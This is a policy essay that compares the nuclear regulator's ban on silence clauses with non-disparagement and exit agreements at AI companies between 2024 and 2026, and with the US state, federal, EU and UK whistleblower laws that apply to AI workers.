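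A promise to notify the company of a subpoena is harder to judge. The inspector would still testify, and the company may have a fair reason to want notice, such as protecting trade secrets in a private lawsuit. But notice also gives the company a chance to pressure the witness. The term would be safer if it excluded subpoenas from the NRC and other agencies. Macktal's version, which also required him to resist the subpoena, would clearly break the rule.

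The company could not require the inspector to notify it before contacting the NRC. If it could, it would learn who was about to report it, and an inspector who had already suffered retaliation would have good reason to keep quiet. The NRC's stated preference for internal reporting did not apply to workers who felt unable to talk to their managers.

A general non-disparagement promise can bar an employee from reporting safety problems to the government. In an example from Ghasemian, an employee agrees not to make disparaging statements about a licensee to various people, including "governmental organizations", even if the employee believes the statements are true. The clause defines disparagement to include anything that would tend to make the listener question the company's legal compliance or the quality of its services, which would cover a report of a bad weld.

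That clause begins "Except as may be required by law", an exception that covers an inspector who must answer a subpoena but not one who volunteers information. Ghasemian suggested making the clause subject to the employee's right to communicate with the NRC and engage in protected activity, or otherwise narrowing it. Deleting the reference to government would not be enough if the remaining words still covered statements to anyone. In *Macktal v. Brown Root*, Reich had refused to rely on workers to understand why an apparently restrictive term was harmless, and the same reasoning applies here.

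The hardest case is a promise not to speak to the press. The NRC would probably accept a ban on interviews if the agreement clearly left the inspector free to report to agencies and testify, because the NRC refused in 1990 to protect conversations with third parties.

The Labor Department might consider a media interview protected activity. The National Whistleblower Center cited *Wedderspoon v. Milligan*, a 1980 case under a similar employee protection law, in which the department protected a worker's contacts with an environmental group and the news media. The NRC's rule takes its definition of protected activity from Section 211, and the NRC acknowledged in 1998 that courts and the department had interpreted the term broadly. If the law protects an interview, a promise not to give one would seem to break the rule, regardless of what the NRC intended in 1990.

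The press can also be how the regulator finds out about a worker's concerns, as it was with Macktal.

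## AI companies' exit agreements and the laws on them, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Even admitting that the promise existed was a breach, according to her article, as quoted by Willison (2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

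This was a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids even criticism based on public facts. Piper wrote that a former employee might break it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published research was poor. The papers also contained nondisclosure terms, which protect confidential information and are much more common.

An online post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, dates the practice to at least 2017. It alleges that OpenAI threatened to take back the equity of people who refused to sign, or to stop them from selling it. The second threat was serious because OpenAI was private, so staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. The post adds that anyone who signed took on unlimited personal liability for later harm to the company's finances or reputation.

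Macktal got $15,000 he would not otherwise have had, whereas OpenAI was threatening to take away something its staff had already earned, which is harder to defend as a bargain. OpenAI also used its terms routinely, with people who had no dispute to settle.

### What OpenAI withdrew

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, would not sign. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, who credit media coverage with making the company back down. (Koch leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, which campaigns on the subject.)

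Soon after Piper's article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed". Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents giving OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. In two cases she reviewed, employees had only seven days to sign their exit papers.

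Altman's signature makes his account harder to accept, although a chief executive may well sign a long document without studying every clause. His statement that OpenAI never took back any equity is weak evidence that the threat had no effect, because the company had no reason to carry it out against people who signed and kept quiet.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), but not those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

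In 1989 the NRC had told nuclear companies to write similar letters to workers. OpenAI wrote its letters after bad publicity, without an order from any regulator. They went further than the nuclear letters in one respect, by freeing people to criticise the company in public and not just to speak to an agency.

### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's concession in May concerned criticism, but a letter of 1 July 2024 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, alleged that the company's agreements also discouraged staff from reporting to the government. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reports that one or more whistleblowers alleged that employees had to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any reward the government might pay for their information.

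The whistleblowers' letter asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's "prior NDAs" and to review the company's current efforts to comply, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). At least part of the complaint therefore concerned terms that OpenAI may already have dropped. OpenAI told The Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

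Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, whose office gave the letter to reporters, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements "may be stifling" disclosures to regulators.

If the allegation about consent is accurate, that term was worse in one way than Macktal's silence clause. His agreement let him, at least on paper, call an NRC inspector without asking Brown & Root. A company whose consent is required can refuse, and even if it agrees, it learns who is about to report it.

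### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They feared harms ranging from misinformation to human extinction. They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help because they focused on illegal conduct.

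The signatories asked AI companies to make commitments, which Quartz reproduced. A company would not make or enforce any agreement barring criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits. It would also create an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and wanted protection for people who published confidential information about risks only if other channels had already failed.

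These were voluntary commitments, and a company could later change its mind about them.

### What Anthropic and Google did

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had also used non-disparagement terms. McCandlish, one of its founders, said in 2024 that Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them from its standard documents. Anyone who had signed such terms could now say so, but Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements.

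McCandlish expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. A critic who had seen some of the agreements replied that they clearly forbade it. Macktal's agreement had also required its terms to be kept secret.

In the October 2024 version of its main statement of safety commitments, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic went further than removing the default terms by promising not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could "impede or discourage" staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The NRC's rule also covers terms that "discourage", but it does not protect public statements. The NRC can fine a company for breaking its rule, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

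Both companies have since published procedures for reporting concerns. Anthropic's covers suspected breaches of its scaling policy, and AIWI pointed out that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among leading AI companies. OpenAI promises protection from retaliation to people who raise concerns in good faith (*Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

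The dispute at Google DeepMind was still going on in November 2026. The Washington Post, which reviewed one contract and interviewed two workers, reported that some London employees' contracts barred them from criticising Google even after they left. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) says the dispute intensified after Sofia Liguori, a former research engineer, told the BBC that she opposed Google's military work. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, which many had signed as a condition of employment.

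Google replied that it did not enforce the restriction against former employees, had changed its terms for new employees, and had always encouraged open discussion of safety. But The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* noted that Google had not rewritten the old contracts. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

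That may be unfair about Google's motives, since companies often leave old wording in place out of inertia. But the employee was right about the effect, which had also worried Labor Secretary Reich in Macktal's case. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it.

Companies sometimes enforce such terms. Meta, which owns Facebook, went to an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, from promoting a memoir about her time there. The arbitrator also ordered her to retract disparaging comments, according to *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026). She sued Meta in 2026, alleging that the company had violated her right to free speech, according to Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*. Meta disputes the book and her legal case. Her allegations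 mostly concern social media, but her experience could reasonably worry a researcher deciding whether to criticise an AI company.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested. Anthropic therefore had no vested equity to use as leverage against him, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

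David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned soon afterwards. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was "broken" and repeated the criticism to Simon in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). OpenAI responded that it continued to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

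The reports of the two men's resignations do not mention a non-disparagement agreement, so it is unclear whether either had signed one. If they had, it did not stop them. Robinson's case is more informative because he had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he had joined while the old exit terms were in use and probably had substantial vested equity. His essay is some evidence that OpenAI really changed its policy, but it is not evidence about people who left that autumn and kept quiet.

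### The SEC's rule on reporting

Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities law violation. The rule explicitly bans enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against that person to impede such communication.

In April 2015, KBR, the successor to Brown & Root, became the first company the SEC penalised under Rule 21F-17. KBR had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a confidentiality statement acknowledging that they could be disciplined or dismissed if they discussed the interview without the legal department's permission.

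The SEC acted on the wording of the statement alone. It knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings, and added a sentence saying that employees could report possible violations to any federal agency without permission. It also agreed to contact US employees who had signed the old version since August 2011. Apart from the fine, the remedy was similar to what the NRC had asked of Brown & Root in 1989.

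The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards. Being private would therefore not have been a defence for OpenAI, whose agreements allegedly did the same.

For AI safety, the main difficulty is that the SEC's rule protects only reports about possible securities violations. A researcher might think a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company has misled investors about that danger, the researcher may have something to report to the SEC. But if the company has told investors the truth, a reckless decision to release the model is probably not a securities violation, and the rule does not protect a report about it. SEC staff are also poorly placed to judge whether the researcher is right about the model.

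### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the state law closest to the NRC rule. It applies to frontier developers, which are developers of the AI models that take the most computing power to train. They may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against an employee for such a report. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem.

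The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, roughly a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The second ground may be more useful. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a broken commitment without having to predict a disaster. This gives the company's commitments some legal force, but employees have less to report if the company commits to little.

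SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which is a serious gap. An engineer who trains a model but has no safety duties may not qualify, however much they know. A nuclear law that protected only quality inspectors would have left out Macktal, an electrician. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of workers, but mainly when they report a breach of the law.

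A worker can sue under SB 53 for an injunction and recover legal fees. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for breaches of the law's transparency requirements, which are separate from its whistleblower section.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the version the legislature passed in 2025 has no section on whistleblowers or their contracts. AI workers there have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It forbids retaliation against current and former employees who tell a supervisor or public body about illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health or safety, but it does not expressly ban silence clauses.

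Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The audits could help workers whose concerns never reach a government agency, if their contracts let them speak to the auditor. The state's general Whistleblower Act already forbids employer rules or policies that prevent workers from reporting violations of law to the government.

### European and British law

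The European Union adopted a general Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and article 87 of its AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of that act since 2 August 2026.

The directive protects former workers, job applicants, contractors and shareholders as well as current staff. No policy or condition of employment can waive its protections. A person is not liable for breaking a contractual duty of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Countries must penalise anyone who hinders a report.

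Public statements can qualify too, under stricter conditions. A worker may generally go public if they reported to the authorities and got no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or that the authorities would not handle the matter properly.

British law covers DeepMind's London staff. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can concern danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. But the law protects disclosures to newspapers only in limited circumstances, so a general opinion that Google is careless about AI might not qualify.

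In November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone, even if they had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Wynn-Williams welcomed this but wanted the change to cover old agreements and AI insiders, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). Burnham's plan, as reported, would not help a DeepMind researcher with a concern about an AI model.

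### The bills in Congress

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report to federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or their managers. They could report AI-related violations of federal law and weaknesses that might let someone steal the technology. They could also report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure broke no law.

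Under the bill, a worker could complain to the Labor Department, as nuclear workers do, and win reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights. The bill had not become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen the proposals before it.

Three broader bills would create a federal regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none was law by 4 December 2026. The bills are relevant to exit agreements mainly because they would give workers a regulator better equipped to receive their reports.

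### How the laws compare with the NRC rule

| Law and status | Who is protected | Which agreements | Which recipients | Which subjects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC rule, in force since 1990 | Employees of nuclear licensees, applicants and contractors | Any affecting employment | The NRC, the employer, Congress and certain proceedings | Possible violations and other matters the NRC regulates | Fines or action against a licence |
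| SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011 | Anyone | Any used to impede a report | SEC staff | Possible breaches of securities law | Fines and orders to change practices |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Any that prevents a protected report | State attorney general, federal authorities, and some managers and colleagues | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53 | Lawsuit by the worker |
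| New York RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | No whistleblower section | None | None | None | None for silence clauses |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors and others | Any that would waive or limit the directive's protections | Employer, authorities and sometimes the public | Breaches of the AI Act | Set by each country |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Employees and independent contractors | Any that waives the bill's rights | Federal regulators, US attorney general, Congress and managers | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and serious dangers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

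Suppose a researcher at a California AI company believes it is rushing its tests of whether its models can help people make biological weapons, and reports this. The company has followed its published framework and has not misled investors. The SEC's rule would not cover the report. SB 53 would cover it only if managing such risks was part of the researcher's job and the researcher could reasonably claim that the danger was specific and catastrophic. The federal bill would cover more of the company's staff, but they would also have to identify a substantial and specific danger.

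A nuclear worker could report an equivalent concern more easily. The NRC rule covers any employee and anything within the agency's responsibilities, so an inspector can report doubts about a welding test without first deciding whether the test broke a regulation. The rule also bans terms that "otherwise discourage" reporting, which is broader than SB 53's ban on contracts that "prevent" it. A contract that allowed a researcher to report but made them forfeit their equity for doing so would clearly discourage reporting, but a court would have to decide whether it prevented it.

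The federal bill would void a clause that waives a worker's rights. This would help a worker whom a company sued, but a researcher who did not know about the law might still obey the clause for years. The NRC, by contrast, can punish a company for putting such a clause in a contract.

### Who would receive a report

The NRC wrote its ban to protect its access to information. It already had engineers who could assess a report, inspectors who could visit the plant, and power over the company's licence. When Macktal finally gave his interview in 1989, technical staff could compare his claims with years of inspection records.

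US AI companies do not need a federal licence to develop a model. An employee can take a concern to California's attorney general, whose office enforces many kinds of law, or to a federal agency that works mainly on issues other than AI. The right to report is less useful if the recipient can't test the model or stop its release.

This argument supports creating a regulator, but it is a weak reason to allow silence clauses until one exists. Agreements people sign today may still bind them when an agency starts asking questions. The NRC discovered this at Comanche Peak, where it had inspectors but no rule on settlements. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would need employees to speak to them freely.

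Robinson has called for AI developers to show the rigour of nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). But nuclear engineers have detailed standards for a weld, while researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. An AI regulator would therefore receive more reports that amounted to professional disagreements. Reviewing them would take time, but a company's lawyers would struggle to know in advance which disagreements mattered.

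### Public criticism

A rule identical to the NRC's would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem. He wanted to be able to warn the public, but in 1990 the NRC refused to protect communications with anyone but itself. OpenAI could have complied with such a rule by adding an exception for regulators, while keeping its lifetime ban on public criticism and its threat to former employees' equity.

The NRC's refusal was easier to defend because a worker barred from speaking to the press could still take the matter to an expert agency. AI workers often have no such agency to turn to. Press coverage, not a regulator, led OpenAI to withdraw its terms. Wynn-Williams made a similar point in her lecture, saying that parliaments, the press and the law were all "outside the building".

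A narrow agreement to avoid public accusations can be justified when a company and a departing employee have a real dispute. Someone who leaves after a quarrel may be unfair to the company, and a mutual agreement also stops the company from attacking them, which can help an employee who wants a good reference and a quiet exit. These reasons do not justify routinely making every departing employee promise lifelong silence under threat of losing equity they have earned.

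### Trade secrets and security

AI companies have a better case for nondisclosure agreements. A model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file may be able to run the model immediately. Training methods can also be valuable to rivals, and details of how a model helped with a biological weapon could themselves be dangerous. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, so the companies evidently see even their safety staff as a possible source of leaks.

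According to The Information, several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legal protection for whistleblowers, arguing that it might reveal their trade secrets. Westinghouse had made much the same objection to the NRC, which answered that its regulations already protected proprietary information.

That answer works for reports to a government office with secure ways of receiving them, and US law already accepts part of it. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of law. An employer that omits notice of this immunity from its confidentiality contracts cannot recover legal fees or some damages if it later sues the employee over a trade secret. But the immunity again depends on suspected illegality, so it may not cover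 a researcher who thinks a lawful AI release is dangerous.

The argument is stronger against disclosure to the public, since information can't be made secret again once a newspaper has printed it. A law could still let employees criticise a company publicly while forbidding them to reveal its model weights, security arrangements or dangerous technical details. A nondisclosure agreement can protect such secrets without suppressing opinions like "The company is releasing models too quickly".

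Cases are harder when the public cannot judge a warning without the confidential evidence. The "right to warn" letter proposed that staff first use a confidential channel, if an adequate one existed, and publish only if that failed. The EU directive has made a similar sequence law. It protects AI companies' secrets for longer than a right to publish immediately would, but sets the authorities a deadline after which a worker may have the right to disclose the information publicly.
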